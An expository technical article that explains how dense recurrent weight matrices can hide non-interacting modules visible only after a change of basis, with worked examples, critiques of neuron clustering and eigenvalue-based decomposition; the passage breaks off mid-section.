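# Hidden block structure in dense recurrent weight matrices

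## Recurrent networks and changes of basis

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A square table of weights, the recurrent matrix, sets how strongly each number in the old state affects each number in the new one. In most trained networks this matrix is dense, meaning that almost none of its entries are zero, and every neuron seems to influence every other. Yet a dense matrix can describe two or more subsystems that do not interact. Such a matrix has hidden block structure, which becomes visible only in other coordinates for the hidden state, where the nonzero entries all lie in square blocks along the diagonal.

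### The network and its linear case

The classical recurrent network follows the equations

$$h_t = \varphi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad y_t = C h_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state with one entry for each of $n$ neurons, and $y_t$ is the output. The $n \times n$ matrix $W$ is the recurrent matrix, $U$ feeds the input into the hidden state, $b$ is a constant offset, and $C$ maps the hidden state to the output. The function $\varphi$ acts on each neuron separately. A common choice is tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

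Recurrent layers have also returned to large language models. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen3-Next design, which the Qwen3.5 models later adopted, uses full attention in only every fourth layer and recurrent layers in the rest. The matrix that carries the state forward in these recurrent layers changes with the input, whereas the classical network uses the same $W$ at every step.

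If $\varphi$ leaves its argument alone, the network is linear:

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b .$$

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *ParaRNN* that this case includes the autoregressive moving average models that statisticians have long used to forecast time series. In the simplest of these models, the hidden state is the forecast of the next observation, the input is the latest observation, and $W$ is the matrix that weights the previous forecast error.

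As Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reverse engineering a network means breaking it into simpler parts that researchers can study in relative isolation, but the obvious candidates, such as single neurons, often do not match any one interpretable computation. If a recurrent network's hidden state splits into parts that do not influence one another, a researcher can analyse how each part behaves over time without tracking the rest.

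The split is easy to see when $W$ is already block-diagonal, with nonzero entries only in square blocks along the diagonal. Cai and colleagues show that each block, with the matching rows of $U$ and $b$, is then a smaller recurrent network, and that the full hidden state is the smaller states placed end to end. This also holds when the update includes tanh, because tanh acts on each neuron separately. But there is no reason to expect training to produce a block-diagonal matrix, so the question is whether a change of coordinates can make a dense matrix block-diagonal.

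### Rewriting the hidden state

Take any invertible $n \times n$ matrix $A$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $A^{-1}$, undoes. Describe the hidden state by $h' = A h$ instead of $h$. No information goes missing, because $h = A^{-1} h'$. Multiplying the linear update by $A$ and slipping $A^{-1}A$, which changes nothing, between $W$ and $h_{t-1}$ gives

$$A h_t = (A W A^{-1})\, A h_{t-1} + A U x_t + A b, \qquad y_t = (C A^{-1})\, A h_t .$$

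This is again a linear recurrent network, with state $h'$ and with new matrices

$$W' = A W A^{-1}, \quad U' = A U, \quad b' = A b, \quad C' = C A^{-1} .$$

Replacing $W$ with $A W A^{-1}$ is a similarity transform. It writes the same linear map in a different basis, which is a set of directions used as coordinate axes.

The outputs stay exactly the same, provided the new network starts from $h'_0 = A h_0$. To see this in one line, set the offset and the starting state to zero and unroll the recurrence:

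$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} C W^k U\, x_{t-k} .$$

The matrices $C W^k U$, which give the effect of an input $k$ steps after it arrives, contain everything an outside observer can learn about the network. In the new coordinates they become $C A^{-1} (A W A^{-1})^k A U$, which equals $C W^k U$ because each $A^{-1}$ cancels with an adjacent $A$. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) states this result as a lemma for state space models, a family of recurrent layers whose state update is linear. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) proves a more general version, in which the matrices may vary with the step and the input and the readout may be nonlinear, as long as $A$ stays fixed.

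That last condition carries a lot of weight. Suppose the basis could change at every step and $W$ is invertible. Then the choice $h'_t = W^{-t} h_t$ turns the recurrence (without offset) into

$$h'_t = h'_{t-1} + W^{-t} U x_t ,$$

where the recurrent matrix is the identity and every coordinate looks independent of every other. Rochau proves that the same trick works for any sequence of invertible transitions. It reveals no modules, because it only moves the dynamics into the matrices that write the inputs and read the outputs. With a fixed basis there is no such escape, and finding blocks is informative.

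*Identification of linear dynamical systems and machine learning* (2020) recounts Rudolf Kalman's proof of a converse result, that a minimal linear system is unique up to a change of basis of its state. A system is minimal if no smaller hidden state would produce the same responses to inputs. The recurrent matrices of two minimal linear networks with identical behaviour therefore differ only by a similarity transform. Input-output data from such a network cannot single out the neurons' own coordinates, although the network's behaviour does determine whether $W$ has blocks in some basis. Networks above the minimal size are less constrained, since they may carry parts of the state that no input affects or that affect no output.

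The same freedom may explain why trained weights look so unstructured. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks on algorithmic tasks, such as adding bit strings, so that they could automatically turn the learned algorithms into Python code. The weights typically looked random to them, even in the smallest network that could do a task. Their explanation is that many settings of the weights give the same behaviour, and that the random starting point of training has in effect applied a random change of basis. Where the state update is linear apart from an offset, their program uses the transform above to bring $W$ as close to diagonal as it can, so that the hidden dimensions stop interacting.

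Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, left the nonlinearity out of their recurrent network partly so that they could change its basis freely. Each input symbol selects its own recurrent matrix and offset. They trained a 35-neuron version to track the nesting depth of two kinds of bracket, up to a depth of five, and to report each count one step late. The matrix for an opening square bracket became readable in a suitable basis. One part raises the square-bracket count by one, up to five, and an identity block leaves the round-bracket count unchanged. Only 24 of the 35 dimensions had a noticeable effect on the computation. They note that an ordinary recurrent network does not allow this freedom, because the effect of a nonlinearity such as tanh depends on the coordinates in which it acts.

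### Four neurons, no zeros

A matrix small enough to check by hand shows how blocks can hide:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 & -0.4 & 0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.1 & -0.4 & -0.1 \\ -0.4 & 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ -0.4 & -0.1 & -0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

None of the sixteen entries is zero. Set neuron 1 to 1 and the others to 0, and let the linear network run without input or offset. The hidden state passes through

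$$(1,0,0,0) \to (0.4,-0.4,-0.4,-0.4) \to (0,0,-0.64,0) \to (0.256,0.256,-0.256,0.256) \to (0.4096,0,0,0).$$

Activity spreads to all four neurons, gathers in neuron 3 with its sign reversed, spreads out again and returns to neuron 1. Someone watching the neurons would probably conclude that they form a single circuit.

Now try states in which neuron 3 copies neuron 1 and neuron 4 copies neuron 2, that is, states of the form $(a, b, a, b)$. Row by row, the multiplication gives

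$$\begin{aligned}
0.4a + 0.4b - 0.4a + 0.4b &= 0.8b \\
-0.4a + 0.1b - 0.4a - 0.1b &= -0.8a \\
-0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4a + 0.4b &= 0.8b \\
-0.4a - 0.1b - 0.4a + 0.1b &= -0.8a
\end{aligned}$$

The result, $(0.8b, -0.8a, 0.8b, -0.8a)$, has the same form as the state it came from. The pair $(a, b)$ is a decaying oscillator that makes a quarter turn and shrinks to 0.8 of its length at each step. Starting from $(1, 0)$, it goes to $(0, -0.8)$, $(-0.64, 0)$ and $(0, 0.512)$, and after four steps it points in its original direction again at about 41% of its original length.

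States in which neurons 3 and 4 take the opposite values of neurons 1 and 2, $(a, b, -a, -b)$, behave differently:

$$\begin{aligned}
0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4a - 0.4b &= 0.8a \\
-0.4a + 0.1b + 0.4a + 0.1b &= 0.2b \\
-0.4a + 0.4b - 0.4a - 0.4b &= -0.8a \\
-0.4a - 0.1b + 0.4a - 0.1b &= -0.2b
\end{aligned}$$

The form again stays the same. Each step multiplies $a$ by 0.8 and $b$ by 0.2, and neither affects the other. So $a$ is a memory that decays slowly, with about half left after three steps, and $b$ is one that decays quickly, with 4% left after two.

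Every possible state is a sum of one state of the form $(a,b,a,b)$ and one of the form $(a,b,-a,-b)$. Sums and differences of neurons pull the two apart, which suggests the change of basis

$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A W A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

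The matrix $A$ is its own inverse. In the new coordinates, the oscillator occupies the upper left block and the memories the lower right one, and the entries linking them are all zero.

The new coordinates explain the puzzling run from neuron 1. The state $(1,0,0,0)$ becomes $(1, 0, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which is equal parts oscillator and slow memory. Two steps later the coordinates are $(-0.64, 0, 0.64, 0)/\sqrt2$, because the oscillator has reversed its sign and the memory has not. The two contributions now cancel on neuron 1 and add up to −0.64 on neuron 3. This pattern comes from two unrelated processes, both spread over the same pair of neurons, whose relative sign changes over time, so neuron 1 did not send a signal to neuron 3 in any useful sense.

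An input can drive more than one block, and an output can read from more than one. Suppose a single input writes only to neuron 1 and the readout reads only neuron 1. In the new basis $U' = (1,0,1,0)^T/\sqrt2$ and $C' = (1,0,1,0)/\sqrt2$, so the input drives both the oscillator and the slow memory, and the output adds them together. A single input pulse produces the outputs 1, 0.4, 0, 0.256, 0.4096 in either basis. The fast memory receives nothing from this input, so it stays at zero if it starts there. A hidden state with three entries would therefore give the same outputs, which means this network is not minimal in Kalman's sense.

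### Invariant subspaces and one-way influence

An eigenvector of $W$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $W$ only rescales, so that $W v = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. In the example, $(1,0,-1,0)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8, and $(0,1,0,-1)$ is one with eigenvalue 0.2. The oscillator turns every real state it acts on, so it has no real eigenvectors, but it has two complex ones, $(1,i,1,i)$ and $(1,-i,1,-i)$, with eigenvalues $0.8i$ and $-0.8i$. A similarity transform changes the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues, because if $Wv = \lambda v$, then $A W A^{-1}$ multiplies $Av$ by the same $\lambda$.

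A subspace is a set of vectors that contains all sums and multiples of its members, such as a line or a plane through the origin. It is an invariant subspace of $W$ if $W$ maps each of its vectors back into it. The multiples of a single eigenvector form the one-dimensional case, as the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham (2023) notes in *What Is an Invariant Subspace?*. For larger ones he gives a compact test. Put a basis of the subspace into the columns of a matrix $X$; the subspace is invariant exactly when $W X = X B$ for some smaller square matrix $B$, which then describes how $W$ acts inside the subspace. For the oscillator,

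$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To make a full coordinate system, one adds further columns $Y$ until $[X\; Y]$ is square and invertible, and takes $A = [X\; Y]^{-1}$. The columns of $Y$ span a complement of the subspace: every state is the sum of one vector from the subspace and one from the complement, in exactly one way. Higham derives the form that $W$ must then take,

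$$A W A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} B & K \\ 0 & D \end{pmatrix},$$

which is block-triangular: it has blocks along the diagonal and couplings on one side only. Write $p$ for the coordinates along $X$ and $q$ for those along $Y$. Without input or offset the update reads

$$p_t = B p_{t-1} + K q_{t-1}, \qquad q_t = D q_{t-1} .$$

An invariant subspace alone thus gives only one-way influence. A state that starts in the subspace stays there, and $p$ never affects $q$. But $q$ can still affect $p$ through $K$, so predicting $p$ requires knowing $q$.

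A module is a part of the hidden state, possibly spread over all the neurons, that evolves without influence from the rest. For a module to be exact, meaning separate in both directions, $K$ must also be zero, which happens exactly when the complement is invariant too. In *Invariant subspace*, a lecture in the online textbook StatLect, Marco Taboga (2021) proves that two subspaces that together make up the whole space are both invariant if and only if the matrix is block-diagonal in a basis drawn from the two. The result extends to any number of subspaces. By this standard, the four-neuron network has three modules rather than two, because each memory is an invariant line by itself. We can still treat the memories as a pair for convenience. The oscillator can't be divided further in real coordinates.

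Every subspace has many complements, and a coupling may come only from a poor choice among them. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The horizontal axis is invariant. The vertical axis is a complement to it but is not invariant, since the matrix sends $(0,1)$ to $(1, 0.5)$. The line through the origin and $(1, -0.3)$ is also a complement, and it is invariant because the matrix sends $(1,-0.3)$ to $(0.5, -0.15)$, half of itself. In the basis $(1,0)$, $(1,-0.3)$, the matrix is therefore diagonal, with entries 0.8 and 0.5, and the coupling vanishes. If the 0.5 in the original matrix were 0.8, the only eigenvectors would be the nonzero multiples of $(1,0)$, so there would be no second invariant line and no basis would separate the two coordinates.

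The removable coupling has a price, which the condition number measures. For an invertible matrix it is

$$\kappa(A) = \|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\| ,$$

where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, explains that $\kappa(A)$ is at least 1 and grows without limit as $A$ approaches a matrix with no inverse. For a change of basis, $\kappa(A)$ bounds how much a relative error in the hidden state can grow on the way into the new coordinates. The four-neuron example has the best possible value, 1, because its $A$ keeps all lengths and angles. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,-0.3)$ lie only about 17 degrees apart, and the change to that basis, with both vectors scaled to length one, has a condition number of about 6.8.

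$\kappa(A)$ also limits what one can infer from the eigenvalues about the size of the hidden state. When a fixed basis makes $W$ diagonal, a bound that Rochau gives implies that $k$ steps without input can multiply the state's length by at most $\kappa(A)\,\rho^k$, where $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. The two-neuron network has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.5, so its state decays in the long run, but a single step can still lengthen it by a factor of about 1.34. In the four-neuron network, every step shortens the state to at most 0.8 of its length.

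## Why grouping neurons can miss the modules

The usual search for subsystems in a weight matrix leaves the coordinates alone and sorts the neurons into groups. It treats the network as a graph with one node per neuron. The link between two neurons has the average absolute weight of the connections in the two directions:

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac12\left(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|\right).$$

A clustering algorithm then searches for groups of neurons with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. Reordering the rows and columns of $W$ to put each group's members together makes such groups visible as dense squares along the diagonal.

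A common score for a grouping is the normalised cut, which *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) defines for groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ as

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{weight of the links leaving } X_i}{\text{vol}(X_i)} .$$

The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the link weights at every neuron in the group. A score of 0 means no link crosses between groups. Finding the grouping with the lowest score is NP-hard, as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large networks. Spectral clustering approximates the answer. It forms the matrix $I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link weight, and takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and the algorithm groups neurons whose coordinates lie close together.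 The eigenvectors of $I - D^{-1}S$ generally differ from those of $W$.

Even a random graph has a best cut, so a cut's low score should be compared with a baseline. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which studies feedforward networks, uses a baseline of 50 networks made by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, with $k = 12$ clusters throughout.

The procedure assumes that each neuron belongs to exactly one module and that the absolute size of a weight measures how closely two neurons are related. Neither assumption holds in the four-neuron network, whose two modules are an oscillator and a pair of memories.

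### Cutting the four-neuron network

Five of the six links between different neurons in that network have weight 0.4, and the link between neurons 2 and 4 has weight 0.1. The total is 2.1, leaving out each neuron's connection to itself, which no cut can sever. There are seven ways to divide the neurons in two:

| Grouping | Weight severed | Share of total | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1.3 | 62% | 1.24 |
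| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 1.3 | 62% | 1.24 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1.6 | 76% | 1.56 |
| neuron 2 or neuron 4 alone | 0.9 | 43% | 1.27 |
| neuron 1 or neuron 3 alone | 1.2 | 57% | 1.40 |

A graph with six equal links scores 1.33 however it is divided, so the best score here is close to that of a graph with no structure. Spectral clustering with $k = 2$ does not even find the best cut, because its second eigenvector, $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, places neurons 1 and 3 together, midway between neurons 2 and 4. The algorithm therefore splits off either neuron 2 or neuron 4 at random.

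Reordering neurons is a very restricted change of basis because it moves the entries of $W$ without altering them. If a four-neuron matrix has no zeros, none of its 24 orderings will have the zeros needed to show separate blocks. A general change of basis has sixteen adjustable numbers, and the one that reveals the blocks takes sums and differences of neurons. Both modules use every neuron, so assigning a neuron to one module wrongly excludes it from the other.

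Dropping the signs of the weights also loses information. If all sixteen weights were positive, the graph would be the same, but any state of the memory pair, $(a, b, -a, -b)$, would go to zero in a single step, erasing both memories. The decaying oscillator would also be replaced by a pattern of activity that grows by about 35% per step.

### Visible clusters that still interact

The opposite mistake is to take a visible cluster for an independent subsystem. Consider two neurons with the matrix

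$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In this two-neuron network, each neuron looks like its own cluster. A widely used score, $Q$, is the share of connection weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance. It can reach at most 0.5 with two equal groups, and here it is 0.49. Yet if neuron 1 starts at 1 and neuron 2 at 0, after 100 steps they are at about 0.57 and 0.43, because the weak coupling between them acts at every step and its effects accumulate. The exact modules are the sum of the two neurons, which never decays, and their difference, which shrinks by 2% per step.

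The same caution applies to larger matrices with visible blocks. In *Organizational Regularities in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2025) build modular matrices by placing blocks of strong random weights in a weaker background. Every entry stays nonzero unless they remove the background entirely.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how separate groups of neurons must be before they do separate jobs. They built two densely connected recurrent sub-networks of 100 tanh neurons each and varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between them, which gives $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$. Each sub-network saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise, so the two halves needed to exchange only one bit. They measured specialisation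 in three ways: retraining a narrow readout on each digit, searching for the weights that mattered for each digit, and correlating activity across inputs that shared a digit. On the readout and correlation measures, specialisation began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. On the weight search, it rose more gradually, but not substantially until about $Q = 0.4$. A network with $Q = 0.35$, or about 18% of the cross-connections, could show almost no specialisation.

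Béna and Goodman (2025) again found only weak specialisation above $Q = 0.4$ in a later version with 25 neurons per sub-network (*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*). Specialisation increased when neurons or cross-connections were scarce, and strong correlation between the two digits prevented it. Pushing training towards clustered weights may not help either. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), this lowers accuracy and does not give the groups meaningful roles.

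### Two cases where the neurons are informative

Sometimes the neurons do reveal the mechanism. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing the visible outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the output statistics of such models. The networks they analysed most closely had 150 neurons, 100 noise inputs and the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero. For each setting, they trained three networks from different random starts.

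In a network that imitated a two-state model, activity lingered in one region, jumped to a second and later jumped back. Two groups of three "kick" neurons triggered the jumps, one group for each direction. The weights within each triplet were positive, and those between the triplets were negative. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulated the input noise. Each excited its own members and one triplet, and inhibited the other large group and the other triplet. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, the network stayed trapped in its current region. When they doubled the kick neurons' activity, the network overshot the next region.

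These groups are easy to see in the weight matrix once one knows which neurons to look at. But they inhibit one another, so they are parts of a single interacting circuit rather than modules in the strict sense. Torre and colleagues identified the kick neurons by their total input, not by clustering weights. They looked for neurons whose input was strongly negative while activity lingered but rose through zero, where ReLU switches a neuron on, around a jump. In a network imitating a model with three states, the kick groups stayed the same, but the noise-accumulating groups had to be identified separately for each of three subspaces, so even here some neurons may have more than one role.

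Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, used the timing of neurons' activity to find structure in the recurrent weights. They trained 100-neuron networks to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, and 25-neuron networks to recognise handwritten digits from pixels that arrived one at a time in scrambled order. The recurrent matrix started as a multiple of either the identity or a random orthogonal matrix. After training, they gave each network a single pulse, let it run for 100 steps without input and ranked the neurons by the time of their peak activity. They then averaged the weights between neurons separated by the same number of ranks.

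Connections from earlier to later neurons were stronger on average than those running back, with a clear peak in the forward direction. The untrained networks showed this pattern weakly or not at all. Training had therefore produced something like a chain, along which activity passes from neuron to neuron. It had also made the eigenvectors less perpendicular. Henrici's index, which is 0 for a matrix with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, rose from 0 to averages between 1.0 and 2.7. In LSTMs, recurrent networks that use gates to control what they keep, Orhan and Pitkow found the chain pattern in the matrix of the tanh update but not in those of the three sigmoid gates.

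The second step of their method, checking the weights, is important because activity can look like a chain when the weights don't form one. In the four-neuron network, the response to a pulse at neuron 1 peaks in absolute value first there, then at neurons 2 and 4, and then at neuron 3, which looks like a chain. But the weights that run one stage forward average zero, and so do those that run one stage back, so the test correctly finds no chain. Graph clustering can wrongly split a real chain. Cutting a chain of 100 neurons in the middle severs only one of its 99 links, so the split scores very well, even though all the activity in the second half comes from the first unless the second half receives outside input.

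### When modules line up with neurons

In a linear network trained with the usual penalty on squared weights, rotating the hidden state changes neither the outputs nor the penalty, so nothing in this objective favours modules that line up with single neurons. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that requiring activity to be nonnegative breaks this symmetry. If activity also uses energy, the most efficient way to represent two variables can be to give each neuron only one.

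Suppose two independent variables $e_1$ and $e_2$ each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ can fall to −1.4, so it needs a constant offset of 1.4 to stay nonnegative. Two neurons that carry $0.8e_1$ and $0.6e_2$ separately need offsets of 0.8 and 0.6. Energy grows with the square of activity, and $1.4^2 = 1.96$, whereas $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, for independent variables with equal and symmetric ranges, the nonnegative linear code that uses the least energy for a given total variance has at most one variable per neuron. In the shallow linear networks they trained, neurons separated the variables only when nonnegativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty were all present.

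A later correction to their paper limits its second theorem, about recovering variables from mixed observations, to neurons that respond linearly to the variables. In the counterexample, four neurons each apply ReLU to a mixture of two variables, and together they use half the energy of the best linear code. The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced independence with an exact condition that allows correlated variables. In their setting, neurons encode a list of variables $s$ linearly, a linear readout recovers them perfectly, activity is nonnegative, and the cost combines squared activity with squared weights. Subtract each variable's mean, and choose its sign so that it reaches at least as far up as down. In the cheapest code each neuron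 then carries at most one variable if and only if

$$\left(\min\, w^{\top} s\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \langle s_j s_k \rangle \;>\; \sum_j w_j^2 \left(\min s_j\right)^2$$

for every weighting $w$ that mixes two or more variables. The minima run over the data, and the angle brackets denote averages. The condition always holds if every pair of variables takes all combinations of its extreme values. What matters most is thus whether extremes can occur together, and in one of their tests, removing a single data point turned a separated code into a mixed one. This sensitivity comes partly from the demand for perfect recovery, since a network that tolerates some error ignores very rare points.

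For recurrent networks, the condition predicts that whether two oscillations share neurons depends on the ratio of their frequencies. Dorrell and colleagues studied linear networks that produce two cosine waves, each of which needs an undamped version of the four-neuron network's oscillator. If one frequency is twice the other and the waves start in step, then $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ equals 1 whenever $\cos\theta = -1$. The two waves never reach their minima together, so neurons that mix the two waves save energy. With an irrational ratio, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the two oscillators occupy separate neurons. They also separated for whole-number ratios in which neither frequency is a multiple of the other, though the proof covers only some of these cases. ReLU networks behaved the same way on a related task. In ReLU networks trained to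 copy the activity of random tanh networks, correlated signals stayed separate as long as their extreme combinations remained in the data.

Other pressures can also tie structure to neurons. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (*Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, 2024) found that networks trained under spatial and communication constraints develop readable modular wiring. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, 2025) made groups of neurons differentiate by training the groups to share as little information as possible.

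The energy argument does not carry over directly to tanh networks, whose activity can be negative. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained 100 networks in each of six designs, using ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons with and without the rule that a neuron only excites or only inhibits. They plotted each neuron by its responses across trials of a decision task. ReLU and sigmoid neurons spread along the arms of a cross, while tanh neurons formed one large central cluster with a few outliers. ReLU and sigmoid networks also inhibited the nodes that represent irrelevant stimuli, whereas tanh networks drove those nodes into saturation, where further input has almost no effect. Failing to find groups of neurons in a tanh network is therefore weak evidence that its recurrent matrix has no modules.

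## Splitting a matrix by its eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of $W$ can be used to find its modules without sorting the neurons. Each real eigenvector spans an invariant line, and each conjugate pair of complex eigenvectors gives an invariant plane. If these lines and planes together fill the state space, grouping them in any way gives a basis in which $W$ is block-diagonal. The method takes a few lines of code, but it succeeds on almost every matrix, including random ones, so we learn little from its success about how a trained network works.

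### From eigenvectors to blocks

A standard numerical routine returns the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $W$. If the eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix $V$, and the matching eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, then $WV = V\Lambda$. When $V$ has an inverse, $V^{-1}WV = \Lambda$, so the change of basis $A = V^{-1}$ makes $W$ diagonal, and $W$ is called diagonalisable.

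Some entries of $\Lambda$ may be complex. For a real $W$ they come in pairs $a \pm bi$, with eigenvectors $p \pm iq$, where $p$ and $q$ are real vectors. Separating the real and imaginary parts of $W(p+iq) = (a+bi)(p+iq)$ gives

$$Wp = ap - bq, \qquad Wq = bp + aq .$$

The plane spanned by $p$ and $q$ is therefore invariant, and in the basis $p, q$ the matrix acts on it as

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ -b & a \end{pmatrix} = r\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \sqrt{a^2+b^2} .$$

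In these coordinates, each step rotates the state by $\theta$ and multiplies its length by $r$. In the four-neuron network, the eigenvalue $0.8i$ has the eigenvector $(1,i,1,i)$, so $p = (1,0,1,0)$, $q = (0,1,0,1)$, $r = 0.8$ and $\theta$ is a right angle. This is the decaying oscillator found earlier by hand. Rochau uses the same replacement to turn any complex recurrence into a real one with twice as many coordinates, which works because the $2 \times 2$ blocks multiply as the complex numbers do. Such pairs are common in practice. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units* trained both linear and nonlinear dense networks and found that complex eigenvalues arose naturally in each.

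The next step is to choose groups of eigenvalues, keeping each complex pair together. For a group $G$, let $V_G$ hold its columns of $V$ and let $L_G$ hold the same-numbered rows of $V^{-1}$. The projector onto the group is

$$P_G = V_G L_G .$$

Multiplying a state by $P_G$ keeps the part that belongs to the group and removes the rest. The projectors of all the groups add up to the identity, and each one commutes with $W$, meaning that $P_G W = W P_G$. Multiplying the linear update by $P_G$ therefore gives

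$$P_G h_t = W\,(P_G h_{t-1}) + P_G U x_t + P_G b ,$$

in which no other group appears. For the oscillator and the pair of memories in the four-neuron network, the projectors are

$$P_{\text{osc}} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{mem}} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\\-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They split the state $(1,0,0,0)$ into $(0.5,0,0.5,0)$ and $(0.5,0,-0.5,0)$.

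A projector can read neurons on which its module has no effect. Take the earlier two-neuron matrix with rows $(0.8, 1)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Subtracting 0.5 from its diagonal gives a matrix that erases the eigenvector for 0.5 and multiplies the one for 0.8 by 0.3, so dividing by 0.3 gives the projector onto the latter:

$$P_{0.8} = \frac{W - 0.5 I}{0.8 - 0.5} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3.33 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

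This module lies entirely along neuron 1, but its activity depends on both neurons, and neuron 2 counts more than three times as much as neuron 1. Computing the projector requires dividing by the gap between the eigenvalues, so its entries can become very large when two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

### Repeated eigenvalues and Jordan blocks

If two eigenvalues are equal, the division fails altogether, and the outcome depends on the matrix. When $W = 0.8I$, every direction is an eigenvector, and the plane splits into two invariant lines in infinitely many ways. The matrix

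$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the same eigenvalues but, as noted earlier, only one invariant line, so it is not diagonalisable. It is a Jordan block: a square matrix with a single number $\lambda$ all along its diagonal, ones directly above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every square matrix becomes a row of Jordan blocks along the diagonal in a suitable complex basis, and the blocks are unique up to their order. This is the Jordan form of the matrix. A diagonalisable matrix is the case in which every block has size one.

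The basis for a block of size $m$ is a chain of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ with

$$(W - \lambda I)v_1 = 0, \qquad (W-\lambda I)v_j = v_{j-1} .$$

Only $v_1$ is an eigenvector. Influence runs only down the chain, from $v_m$ to $v_1$. The block's nonzero invariant subspaces are nested, starting with the line through $v_1$, then the plane spanned by $v_1$ and $v_2$, and so on. They all contain $v_1$, so no two can be complements, and the block is a single module that cannot be split.

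Its behaviour over time also differs from that of separate modes. The powers of $J$ are

$$J^k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8^k & k\,0.8^{k-1} \\ 0 & 0.8^k \end{pmatrix},$$

so a single pulse in the second coordinate drives the first to 1, 1.6, 1.92 and 2.048 before it begins to fade.

Two familiar mechanisms have the form of a Jordan block. In a delay line, each unit copies the previous unit's value from the step before, and an input drops out at the end of the line, which gives a Jordan block with $\lambda = 0$. A moving object's position changes by its velocity at every step, and its velocity stays constant unless a force acts, so position and velocity form a Jordan block of size two with $\lambda = 1$. Neither mechanism can be split into two subsystems that run separately.

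### Why almost every matrix splits

Repeated eigenvalues are an exact coincidence. The eigenvalues of a $2 \times 2$ matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ are

$$\tfrac12\left(a + d \pm \sqrt{(a-d)^2 + 4bc}\right),$$

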